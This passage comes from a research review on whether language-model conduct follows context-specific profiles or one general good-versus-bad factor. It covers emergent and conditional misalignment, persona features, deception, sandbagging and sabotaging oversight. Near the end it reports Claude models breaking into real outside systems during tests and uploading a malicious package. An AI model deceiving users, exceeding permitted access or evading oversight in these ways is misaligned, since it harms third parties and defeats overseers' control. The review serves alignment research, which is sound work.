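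Context also changed the choices of Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than those of Llama-3.1-8B, in 33 of 60 comparisons versus 15. This makes Claude more sensitive to context overall, as one child might react more strongly than another to everything at camp. A signature would require the models to differ in which contexts change their choices, and in which direction.

A second experiment gave hints of such profiles. The models chose between 50 outcomes, such as saving a life, receiving money or avoiding shutdown. The overall order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of .96 between contexts, but it changed more within some categories. Mistral Small 4's ranking of outcomes that affected the model itself varied considerably between contexts, with a correlation as low as .40, while both Llama models ranked these outcomes identically every time. Claude's rankings varied more for money,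 largely because debts counted for more in a Reddit post. Each of these category correlations covers only a few outcomes, so one or two reversals can lower it a lot. Researchers would need to remove the shifts the models share and repeat the experiment with newly worded contexts to learn whether such differences last.

Trhlik and colleagues also estimated exchange rates, such as how much money a model treats as equal to one life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that gap comes from comparing the highest and lowest of five imperfect estimates, which would differ even if the true rate stayed the same. Between two contexts, the rate typically changed by a factor of about 1.55. Still, context could change which outcome a model preferred. In school essays, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one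 death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other contexts.

A smaller test in the same paper comes close to measuring cross-situational consistency. Nine models each wrote 2,500 texts across the five contexts, and the researchers ranked the models in each context on the emotions and Big Five traits their writing expressed. The published agreement between contexts implies an average rank correlation of about .58. That is well above Hartshorne and May's .20, but each model's score averages hundreds of texts, which tends to raise correlations. The models' scores were also very close together, so small changes could alter the ranking.

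### Profiles from 3,200 scenarios

*Your LLM, Your Style* comes closer to testing behavior. It describes 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behavior, and its four kinds of prompt include first-person decisions, advice and tasks. For example, a model might have to decide whether to take a risk itself or tell a user whether to take it. Models showed stable profiles that differed from one another and departed substantially from the models' questionnaire answers. The profiles were reproducible within one kind of prompt but changed between kinds.

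A search for signatures should find reproducible differences between models, but a profile across 20 behaviors is different from a profile of one behavior across situations. A model that is more cautious and warmer than others differs in its average levels. A model has an if-then profile if, compared with other models, it is cautious when advising a user and reckless when carrying out a task itself. The shifts between kinds of prompt could include such patterns if they differ between models and recur with new scenarios.

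### Neurons for a topic and features for a trait

Some researchers have looked inside the model for the source of these patterns. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) cite CAPS and set out to test whether two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, have a similar organization. They prompted each model to show a high or low level of a Big Five trait while answering questions on 30 topics, such as dating, philosophy and fashion. They then looked for "persona neurons," small computing units that were active at least 10 percentage points more often at one level of the trait than at the other.

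The persona neurons for a trait depended heavily on the topic. On a map of the activity, the two most distant topics within one trait were about as far apart as two different traits. Questions also formed distinct clusters by topic. Wei and colleagues conclude that models have stable situation-behavior patterns like those of people.

The clusters may reflect only the questions' topics. A question about fashion and one about philosophy contain different words and would probably activate different neurons even in a model with no persona. The statistical method also looks for the directions that best separate labeled groups, and the labels were the topics. A useful control would test whether neurons unrelated to the persona form equally distinct clusters. CAPS also implies that individuals differ in how they link situations to reactions, so the two models' patterns would have to differ in a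 stable way.

Wei and colleagues then used the topic-specific neurons to strengthen a trait while the model answered. On two tests scored out of 10, their method averaged 9.59 and 9.26, compared with 9.43 and 9.09 for an earlier method that did not account for topic. Using the topic raised scores only slightly, though both methods scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement.

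Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, found something closer to a general trait. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, and selected one feature for each Big Five trait in an 8-billion-weight model. They then strengthened or weakened each feature while the model gave advice in a separate set of situations. The model normally chose the extraverted option 45 percent of the time, but 66 percent when they strengthened the extraversion feature and 40 percent when they weakened it. Changing the openness feature had almost no effect (54 and 52 percent, compared with 52 percent normally).

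These percentages average over all the situations, so they don't show whether the extraversion feature raised extraverted choices everywhere or mainly at parties. On other social tasks, strengthening the feature improved results on expressing oneself and seeing another person's perspective but worsened results on managing details.

The two findings are compatible. Mischel and Shoda expected people to differ both in how easily a thought or feeling becomes active and in what it leads to. A feature that raises extraversion across many situations resembles the first kind of difference, and topic-specific neurons could be part of the second. Neither study compares many models to show which kind accounts for more of the differences between them.

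### One persona in several settings

If each persona counts as an individual, a researcher can create thousands of individuals from one model. Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, did this with invented police officers, each with a life history and a style such as "Tough Cop" or "Problem Solver." The personas chose among six actions in police scenarios, and each action represented a different trait. In about 4 million responses, mostly from a small model, the personas' tendencies were stable across repeated runs. Their trait scores also correlated with results on separate tests of truthfulness and emotional understanding.

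This is good evidence that a persona has a stable average, but not that it has an if-then profile.

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave a language model a persona high or low in one Big Five trait and kept that persona fixed across four settings. The model made small talk, argued with a seller over a refund, agreed with a partner on which artworks to save from a fire, and comforted someone who had failed an exam. Another language model then rated the personality expressed in each conversation. The ratings of high and low personas differed more in the small talk and the artwork task than in the refund dispute and the comforting.

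Han and colleagues see this as the flexible behavior that Whole Trait Theory describes. A simpler explanation is a single trait with loadings that differ across settings, since the gap between high and low personas varied by setting. The rating model also had access to the setting, so its ratings may reflect an assumption that disputes involve less warmth.

Word counts showed much less flexibility in the personas' language. Highly agreeable personas scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive-emotion words in all four settings, and disagreeable ones scored 4.6 or 4.7. The model's agreeable personas used cheerful words about as often in an argument over a refund as in small talk, whereas an agreeable person would probably use fewer in the argument.

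### Simulated people who change too little

Some companies and researchers now test surveys and advertisements on simulated people, which are models acting out written personas. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) checked whether such personas change between situations as people do. They used posts by 1,667 Reddit users who had each written in three different forums, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 play personas based on those users.

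In the real posts, stable differences between people accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in Big Five scores. For personas whose descriptions mentioned a trait once, the share was 91 percent, and naming the forum in the prompt lowered it only to 80 percent. A persona described as "anxious" was anxious about everything, from a bank loan to a film.

The real figure of 1 percent is probably far too low for people. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) created the scores by having GPT-4o estimate each writer's traits from features of a single post. They extracted the features in two ways, and the two scores for the same trait correlated only .06 on average. Much of the apparent change within each person must therefore be measurement error. They reported that 72 to 74 percent of the variation was within people and argued that noise would not give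 such similar figures for all 26 traits. But with 1,667 people, pure noise would give nearly the same figure for every trait.

The personas still look much too rigid. A share of 91 percent implies a correlation of about .91 between a persona's scores in two forums, compared with .33 between two moments in the earlier example of students' behavior. The comparison gives no evidence about whether Claude Haiku 4.5 has a signature of its own, because it was prompted to behave like someone else.

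Harry and colleagues also call language models "state-blind," but they mean that the models don't adapt to the person asking, whereas the rigid personas fail to imitate how a person changes. They told three models that a user was, for example, distressed or driven, and the models gave similar answers whichever description they received.

A simulated population could change between forums by the right amount even if everyone in it changed in the same way. Harry and Feng therefore also measured whether each persona changed in the same ways as the real user, after removing the changes typical of similar people. The correlations averaged only about .03. Harry and Feng prove that a fixed persona cannot do better, however large the model, if its description contains no information about that user's particular reactions.

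This proof depends heavily on its assumption, which a persona need not satisfy. A description could say that a woman takes criticism calmly in private but angrily in front of colleagues, which would give the model part of her if-then profile. Harry and Feng tried a less personal approach, in which the forum determined which of several general identities the model acted out. The share of variation that lay between people fell to 28 percent on average, but the model did not match each user's own changes any better.

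## Evidence for a single good-versus-bad factor in language models

A model may rate words or countries in a way of its own, but its good and bad conduct could still follow a simpler rule. The good-versus-bad hypothesis is that one number for each model, multiplied by a weight for each behavior, predicts how well the model behaves everywhere:

conduct = behavior's usual level + weight × model's goodness + noise

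Conduct is how well a model does on one behavior, such as telling the truth or accepting shutdown. The weights can differ between behaviors and between contexts, but they are the same for every model. This is the earlier single-trait account with uneven loadings, applied to models instead of children. Two models with the same goodness should therefore behave equally well in any given context, apart from noise.

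If a single factor explains how behaviors correlate across models, and scores are standardized, the correlation between two behaviors equals the product of their weights on that factor. Suppose the weights are .9 for honesty, .8 for refusing harmful requests and .5 for accepting shutdown. Honesty would then correlate .72 with refusal and .45 with accepting shutdown, and refusal would correlate .40 with accepting shutdown. A single factor could not explain the results if honesty correlated with both of the other behaviors but those two were uncorrelated with each other.

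If the hypothesis is right, developers could improve many kinds of behavior by improving one. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this a good sign for relatively weak AI systems. It also questions whether the models' "goodness" is real goodness, since many things usually accompany goodness but sometimes diverge from it.

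Some of the evidence comes from changing one model and some from comparing many models, and the two kinds need not agree. Retraining a model might increase several bad behaviors together, even if models that are worse on one of them are not generally worse on the rest. Similarly, alcohol makes a person both louder and clumsier, but people who are loud when sober aren't necessarily clumsy.

### A model trained on insecure code

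Emergent misalignment is broad bad conduct that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code without warning of the flaw. Afterward, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of new requests.

The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and praise for Nazi ideology. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

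Betley and colleagues also trained three comparison models, none of which became misaligned in a similar way. One was trained on secure code, another on the same insecure code as the first model but in conversations where the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class, and the third on examples of complying with harmful requests. They suspect that the difference comes from the intention the examples imply, because only the first model was trained on examples of an assistant secretly harming its users.

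Even fine-tuning on lists of numbers can have this effect. The researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then fine-tuned new models on the results with the instruction removed. The lists often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The new models gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, most often when the questions had the same format as the training examples. This was an early sign of conditional misalignment.

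The third comparison model is a problem for the hypothesis. It complied with harmful requests without becoming broadly misaligned, while the models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit harmful requests. If compliance and broad misalignment depended on the same factor, they should have worsened together. A defender of the hypothesis could give refusal a weight near zero, but the factor would then leave out the behavior that many safety tests measure.

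### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-4o's internal activity to find out why training a model on bad code can lead it to talk of enslaving humans. They first reproduced the effect by fine-tuning it on bad advice in eight subjects, including health and car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 that had become more active. They strengthened each of these in the original model to see which ones changed its behavior.

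The most powerful feature was the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models examined from all the aligned ones.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text. Fine-tuning it on dangerous advice about car brakes strengthens a malicious character, because that character makes such answers more likely. The character's opinions about power, money and other people then appear in answers unrelated to cars.

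Training a model on good behavior in one subject can also improve its behavior in others. Wang and colleagues further trained a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Fewer than 150 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 percent, and a similar number of examples of good health advice reduced them to 0.5 percent. This is some of the best evidence for a general factor, because the health advice did not directly correct the model's code or its answers about ruling the world.

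In slides from a seminar at Imperial College London, Soligo (2025) describes similar results for models fine-tuned on insecure code, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. In each model, misalignment corresponded to a direction, a pattern of internal activity that researchers can add or remove. The directions had cosine similarities above .8 with one another, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Removing a single direction made models fine-tuned on different datasets behave well again.

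The removal is stronger evidence than the similarity, because any fine-tuning may produce some similarity. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) compares how activity changed in 24 versions of one model, each fine-tuned toward a different trait. All 276 pairs of changes pointed partly the same way, including those for traits that seemed to be opposites. About half of each change was common to all the versions.

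### Villains in the pretraining text

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked where such features come from. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, which made 17 to 35 percent of the models' answers misaligned. Versions of the same models fine-tuned on good advice almost never gave misaligned answers. But in a version of Gemma 3 27B fine-tuned on good advice, the rate rose to 62 percent when they strengthened a single feature that normally responds to attempts to make an assistant "evil" or "uncensored." Strengthening features chosen at random from those most changed by fine-tuning almost never had such an effect.

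The developers of these models haven't published their pretraining text, so Vetter and colleagues used a million web documents from an open collection as a substitute. They ranked the documents by how strongly they activated the features that caused misalignment. Documents near the top included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and coercion, and sarcastic or mocking opinion pieces.

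This ranking is correlational, so a villain's biography may activate a feature that the model learned from something else. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on the documents, but the human-written texts did not reliably make the models misaligned without also making them incoherent. When another language model turned the same material into questions and answers, misalignment in Gemma 3 reached 10.4 percent, compared with 4.0 percent for questions and answers based on random documents under the same training settings. Both the villainous content and its presentation as an assistant's reply therefore seem to matter.

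### Different kinds of bad conduct

A model that has learned about many villains could become bad in many ways. Wang and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code were more likely to talk about gaining control or violating privacy, while those fine-tuned on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Strengthening the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors. A feature associated with sarcasm did cause factual errors.

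Vetter and colleagues saw similar variety in a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. Its three strongest features produced declarations of world domination, rules about how men and women should behave, and calls for mass political action, all in response to the same prompt. These forms of misalignment could share a common component, but a single number would not be enough to predict which of them would appear.

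A model can also get worse in some ways and not in others. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real programming problems. These models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they gave no misaligned answers on the main test. An evaluator who used that test to measure general goodness would have missed the change.

### Twenty-four models and 37 behaviors

The most direct evidence for a single factor comes from comparing models. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers in 904 scenarios designed to make good conduct difficult. In one scenario, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a startup accelerator and pushes the model to withdraw its criticism. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5. The scenarios covered 37 behaviors, and each model's scores were averaged by behavior.

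Petrova and Burden then ran a principal component analysis on the 37 scores. The first component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, accounted for 60.2 percent of the variance, and the second accounted for 7.8 percent. Only the first explained more variance than random data would be likely to produce. The correlations between behaviors averaged .54, and 95.3 percent of them were positive.

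The weights on this component ranged from .23 for sandbagging (hiding one's abilities) to .96 for strategic deception, except for a weight of −.11 for self-preservation. Petrova and Burden conclude that better-behaved models are less inclined to preserve themselves, although on a scale where 5 is the best conduct, a negative weight would normally mean the reverse. Either way, the relationship is tiny, because the general factor accounts for about 1 percent of the differences in self-preservation. Knowing that a model is honest and hard to manipulate would help little in predicting whether it resists shutdown to protect itself.

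These results are less certain because the study tested fewer models than behaviors. Even if the 24 models were a random sample, a correlation of .54 could reflect a true value from about .17 to .77. The models are also less varied than a random sample, since several come from the same developer and probably share much of their training. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the factor structure may not be stable and call for a larger study.

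### Eight benchmarks and more than one factor

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used many more models, 134, to study how results on eight established safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) correlate. For each benchmark, they estimated one ability score per model, accounting for each question's difficulty and how well it separated models. They then looked for factors behind the eight scores.

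| Number of factors | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 77% |

A single factor fitted badly, scoring .32 on a common measure of misfit, where a close fit requires less than .06. Three factors passed another standard test, but no number of factors fitted closely on the first measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore consider at least two factors well established and the third less certain.

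They call the first factor refusal strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless requests that only looked harmful, such as those in the benchmark OR-Bench-Hard. Scores on that benchmark, which rewards answering, correlated between −.67 and −.77 with scores on two benchmarks that reward refusing. A single factor can produce these correlations if OR-Bench-Hard has a negative weight, but it is hard to call that factor goodness when models that score higher on it refuse more harmless requests.

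The second factor, truthfulness, is a bigger problem for the hypothesis because it was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of .01). The third factor, contextual harm, correlated .65 with refusal strictness. It rests on only two benchmarks, and both score answers by simple text matching, so some of what they share may come from the scoring method.

Refusal by itself looks more unified. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of models from five families on prompts covering 18 kinds of harm in ten languages. The first factor was 7.37 times as large as the second, so a model that refused to help with one kind of harm generally refused to help with others. On a second set of prompts the ratio was 3.31, just above the researchers' minimum of 3. Many of the 61 configurations were the same model with different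 randomness settings, so the sample is less diverse than 61 separate models would be.

Differences between languages are harder to explain with a single factor. Grok's models were the least safe overall and DeepSeek's were among the safest, but both were least safe in English. GPT models fell between them in overall safety and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. If a single factor determined how a model's behavior changed between languages, Grok and DeepSeek should have differed most from each other. Two results weaken this evidence. DeepSeek failed so rarely that its differences between languages must be small, and several GPT configurations were also least safe in English on the second set of prompts.

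### Many versions of the same model

Hunter and colleagues applied factor analysis to changes within a model. They used instructions, examples and fine-tuning to push each of three models toward one trait at a time, which gave 73 to 89 usable versions of each model. They then measured how far each version had moved on the other traits and looked for factors among 19 of the traits.

They found three factors, which together accounted for about half of the variance:

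- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking and power-seeking
- agreeableness and care for the user, as opposed to punitiveness and spite
- honesty and humility, cooperation, and rule-based ethics

The factors were nearly the same in all three models. As in Petrova and Burden's study, self-preservation did not group with the rest. Its largest weight was only −.07.

The statistical method used for this result forces the three factors to be uncorrelated, so it could not reveal a broader factor behind them. When Hunter and colleagues used only the versions that had learned a trait from written examples, 14 to 18 per model, they found support for just one or two factors.

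Some results are hard to reconcile with a good-versus-bad factor. Fine-tuning on cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests (by 0.84 on a standardized scale) and less caring toward users (by 0.52, also standardized). Fine-tuning a model to claim it was sentient increased self-preservation by 1.10. Teaching a model one good trait can therefore make it worse in other ways, at least if a cooperative model learns to do whatever people ask.

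### What else could produce a general factor

A general factor could appear in language models if some developers put more work than others into honesty, refusal and resistance to manipulation all at once, a possibility Petrova and Burden raise themselves. Similarly, students at a well-funded school may be better than others at both algebra and swimming, although neither skill improves the other. A general factor could also reflect overall capability, the habits of a single judge, or averages that hide differences between contexts.

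| Possible cause | Petrova and Burden | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Hunter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training methods | Discussed but didn't test them | Didn't separate them from safety | Studied each model separately and subtracted the average effect of each method |
| Overall capability | Measured it but didn't remove it | Didn't remove it | Compared versions of the same model |
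| A single judge | Used one judge and compared it with people | Used each benchmark's own scoring method | Used one judge and rechecked a sample with another |
| Averaging over contexts | Averaged the scenarios for each behavior | Used one score per benchmark, then repeated the analysis with single questions | Averaged the prompts for each trait |

Training a model on bad code can also lead it to give bad advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. Because changing one behavior can change others, developers' shared training methods can't be the whole explanation for why traits move together. But Hunter and colleagues point out that a written answer rarely expresses only one trait. An agreeable reply usually sounds caring too, so some traits may move together because they appeared together in the training examples.

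Capability could account for a large part of Petrova and Burden's factor. Among the 19 models with a published capability score, that score correlated .72 with the factor, so the two shared about 52 percent of their variance. Without that shared variance, the factor would account for roughly 29 percent of the differences in conduct instead of 60 percent. This correction may be too large, because the developers of the most capable models may also do the most safety training. Still, a model might fail a manipulation scenario for lack of skill rather than goodness, because it didn't understand what the user was doing.

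A single judge could create a general factor by giving polite, fluent models higher scores for everything. Petrova and Burden's judge, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed well with people about scores on 50 scenarios (a correlation of .84) but very little about which specific faults a response contained. The faults may have been ambiguous, but people and the judge may also have been reacting to the same general impression. Hunter and colleagues had a second model rescore 1,200 responses and found a correlation of .92 with the original scores, which rules out a quirk of one judge but not a bias that both models share.

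Separate judges make it less likely that a common bias will link all the benchmarks, but they can make behaviors look less related than they are. This might partly explain why a single factor fit poorly in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, though it's hard to see how scoring differences alone could make strict models refuse more innocent requests.

Averaging matters most for the comparison with if-then profiles. Each of Petrova and Burden's behavior scores averages about 24 scenarios. By the Spearman-Brown formula, such averages will correlate .54 even if single scenarios correlate only about .05, assuming the correlation is the same within and between behaviors. The true correlation between single scenarios is probably higher, since scenarios that test the same behavior should have more in common. But a large general factor among averages is compatible with conduct that varies greatly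 from one scenario to the next, as it was for Epstein's two-week averages of people's behavior.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues partly avoided this problem by repeating their analysis on more than 5,000 individual questions, and a single dimension again fitted worse than two or three. But none of the three studies tested the same behavior in a planned set of contexts and then repeated the test with new prompts, which a search for behavioral signatures would require.

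## Misalignment that depends on context, and what it says about the two pictures

Emergent misalignment is some of the best evidence for a good-versus-bad factor, but researchers have usually tested for it with a few standard questions unrelated to the training examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that models that do well on those questions often behave badly when a question resembles the bad training examples.

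### Two versions of the same question

In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. The fish recipes contained poisonous ingredients, and the rest were harmless. They then asked the models each standard question in two versions, one ordinary and one about the sea or fishing. For instance, a question about a dull road trip became one about a dull fishing trip.

Neither model gave misaligned answers to the ordinary versions. But when a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to three of the sea-related versions, at rates of 1.4, 4.3 and 8.7 percent. It did as well as before on a truthfulness test with no mention of the sea.

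Another experiment trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Its rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4 percent, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the training examples. But when the same questions included an instruction to format the answer like code, a model trained with only 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time.

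Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment: emergent misalignment that appears only when the prompt shares features with the bad training examples. They also found it in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for purposes such as teaching a class. This training had seemed harmless in Betley and colleagues' tests. When the questions mentioned a class, GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, though GPT-4o hardly ever did.

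In the coding format, a larger share of insecure code generally led to more bad answers. For some questions, however, the rate of bad answers rose and then fell as the share increased, and additional training runs confirmed the pattern. This is hard to explain with one level of goodness and a fixed weight for each question, because the answers to every question should then get worse as the model does.

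### Milder results

Two further experiments used training closer to what commercial developers do. In both, models learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction that made lying acceptable. Such instructions are meant to stop bad behavior from spreading, but in these experiments the bad behavior could return when the instruction was given again.

With the instruction present, 21.6 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard questions were misaligned when it had learned from another model's answers. This fell to 11.6 percent with on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it wrote itself. After on-policy training, reworded or opposite instructions had no effect. In a related test, however, on-policy training made little difference to Qwen3-32B.

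Training on examples that included written reasoning reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. Training on the same examples without the reasoning reduced it to 6.3 percent, so the reasoning explains only part of the improvement.

Good examples also helped when they came after the bad ones. GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers in the coding format only 0.41 percent of the time, though this was still about ten times its rate without that format. More misalignment can remain after more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training removed misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests where the model carried out tasks.

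### How broad the bad conduct is

Each picture explains part of these results. Whether the bad conduct appears depends on the context, as it would with an if-then profile. Someone who averaged GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions would miss it almost completely.

Once the bad conduct appears, however, the models give harmful advice, endorse extreme views and deceive users on subjects unrelated to the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues describe this conduct as "not itself narrow." A good-versus-bad factor would produce this breadth, while a separate if-then rule for each behavior would not.

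Misalignment can be broad without being uniform. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 sets of examples and measured changes in eight kinds of bad behavior. A model's rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions correlated strongly with how much its behavior had worsened overall (a rank correlation of .84), but it left 40.5 percent of the variance in the eight-behavior profiles unexplained. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68 percent differed by more than .20 on at least one behavior, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change.

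Deception accounted for most of the largest differences, partly because the scale measures a change as a share of the room left for a behavior to get worse, and the original models already scored between .46 and .70 on deception. For a model that started at .60, a rise to .68 counts as a change of .20. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance variation between training runs. The profiles looked more alike among the most misaligned models, which could mean that these models had all adopted a similar character or that they had little room left to differ.

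### Contexts that select personas

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas," characters that appear only when the prompt contains certain cues. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, take up the idea that bad examples strengthen a malicious character learned during pretraining. They argue that later training normally selects the assistant from the many characters a model has learned and refines it.

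On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Marks and colleagues cite research suggesting that the context of a conversation also matters. For example, emotional conversations can move a model's internal activity away from the region associated with the assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior their account explains.

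Together, these ideas suggest that the context selects a persona, and the persona affects many behaviors at once. In the model trained on fish recipes, an ordinary question would bring out the helpful assistant persona, while a question about fishing would sometimes bring out a dangerous one. The context makes a persona more likely without guaranteeing it, since more than 90 percent of that model's answers were harmless even for the question with the highest rate of harmful answers.

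### How closely this resembles CAPS

In both accounts, one unchanging system behaves differently because situations activate different parts of it. The combined account is especially close to the 2002 version of CAPS, in which a group of situations all led the network to the same stable pattern of activity. Harry and Feng describe people similarly. They add a term for the identity that a context activates in a person to the terms for that person's stable level and response to the situation.

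The two pictures differ partly in the size of their parts. The units of CAPS are single thoughts, feelings, goals and plans, so a man could deceive his boss and be sincerely kind to her in the same conversation. A persona is a bundle of tendencies, so if a malicious persona becomes active, lying, cruelty and bad advice should become more likely together.

A more important difference is that language models may share many of their links between situations and reactions, whereas Mischel and Shoda expect these links to differ from person to person. Models learn their characters from pretraining text, much of which is probably similar from one developer to the next, so many models may have similar villainous characters that respond to similar cues. In that case, context would help a great deal in predicting misalignment, but knowing which model was in use would add little.

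Some evidence suggests that the links do vary. Dubiński and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-4.1 on the same examples, which contained a hidden Adolf Hitler persona. They changed only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. Given an instruction absent from training, some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90 percent of the time. Each figure came from 1,000 answers, so sampling chance cannot explain the gap. But the test used only one question and nine models, and it doesn't show whether ordinary models differ in this way.

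### What Claude models took to be real

In CAPS, a person's reaction depends on how they interpret the situation. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which interpretation seemed to matter. Its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

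In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the evidence it had seen, one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1 percent of its steps.

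Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one point in the incident, stronger evidence that the target was real made Mythos 5 more likely to say it might be, from about 11 percent of replays to 88 percent. But the model still acted outside its test environment in about 45 percent of replays, so its talk of a simulation may have been partly an excuse for continuing. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live reliably stopped it from uploading the package by the route it had planned.

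In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it (69 percent without the evidence and 67 percent with it). A notice saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 percent, so the model's behavior seems to have depended mainly on whether it had permission.

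These two reactions came from different incidents, so they don't show that the models would differ in the same situation. A better comparison comes from replays in which Anthropic put nine models at the same decision points. In the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 declined to go ahead every time, while Mythos 5 declined about 23 percent of the time. At a decision point from another incident, Opus 5 almost never declined, while Mythos 5 declined about 38 percent of the time. Their order reversed, as Maya's and Leo's did when the situation changed. But each incident contributed only one such decision point, so nobody knows whether the reversal would recur with new examples.

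Anthropic also tested eight models in two kinds of simulation. One measured severely harmful actions in hacking exercises, and the other measured attempts to escape a restricted environment. Across the models, the published rates for the two tests correlate at only about .22, and the correlation is negative when Mythos 5 is excluded. This looks like the low consistency that Hartshorne and May found among children, but the two tests differed in the behavior they measured as well as in the situation. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact order of the models.

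### One shape or many

A single factor with uneven loadings would also make conduct depend on context. But it predicts that all models share the same pattern across contexts, stretched or shrunk according to how good each model is, while the idiographic picture predicts that the pattern itself differs between models. The invented rates of bad answers below illustrate the difference.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Coding questions | Sea-related questions |
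|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| B | 2% | 20% | 8% |
| C | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 8% |

Model B is twice as bad as Model A in every context, so the two could differ on a single factor. Model C is worse than Model D on coding questions but better on questions about the sea, so a single factor could explain their difference only if better models behave worse in one of those contexts.

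The models trained on insecure code and on poisonous fish recipes probably resemble C and D. The main experiments tested each model with cues from its own training, so researchers would have to give both models both kinds of question to confirm the resemblance. Even a clear crossing would show only that training can create such links, not that the models people normally use differ in this way.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) compared 23 existing models. They built 11 simulated settings in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the model. They varied 12 features of the settings independently and collected 628,653 responses.

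Some features affected most models similarly. When giving a model a goal, or creating a conflict between its goal and people's wishes, clearly changed its behavior, the change was in the expected direction in 92 percent of cases. This is mainly the usual effect of a situation, just as almost everyone talks more at a party, so it is compatible with both pictures.

Adding irrelevant material to the setting had less uniform effects. Anthropic's models misbehaved more often, Meta's misbehaved less often, Google's hardly changed and OpenAI's varied. This looks like evidence for different shapes, though one factor could still explain it if Anthropic's and Meta's models were at opposite ends of the goodness scale, with Google's in between. Researchers could test this by checking whether a model's reaction to irrelevant material follows from its overall rate of misconduct.

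### The experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would test many models on the same behaviors in the same contexts. It might measure lying, giving dangerous advice and resisting shutdown, each in coding, medical and classroom settings. Researchers would repeat every combination with new prompts to see which patterns recur. After removing the effects that all models share, they could divide the remaining differences as follows.

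| Part of the differences | Example | Picture that predicts a large share |
|---|---|---|
| Model's average | One model behaves worse everywhere | Good-versus-bad factor |
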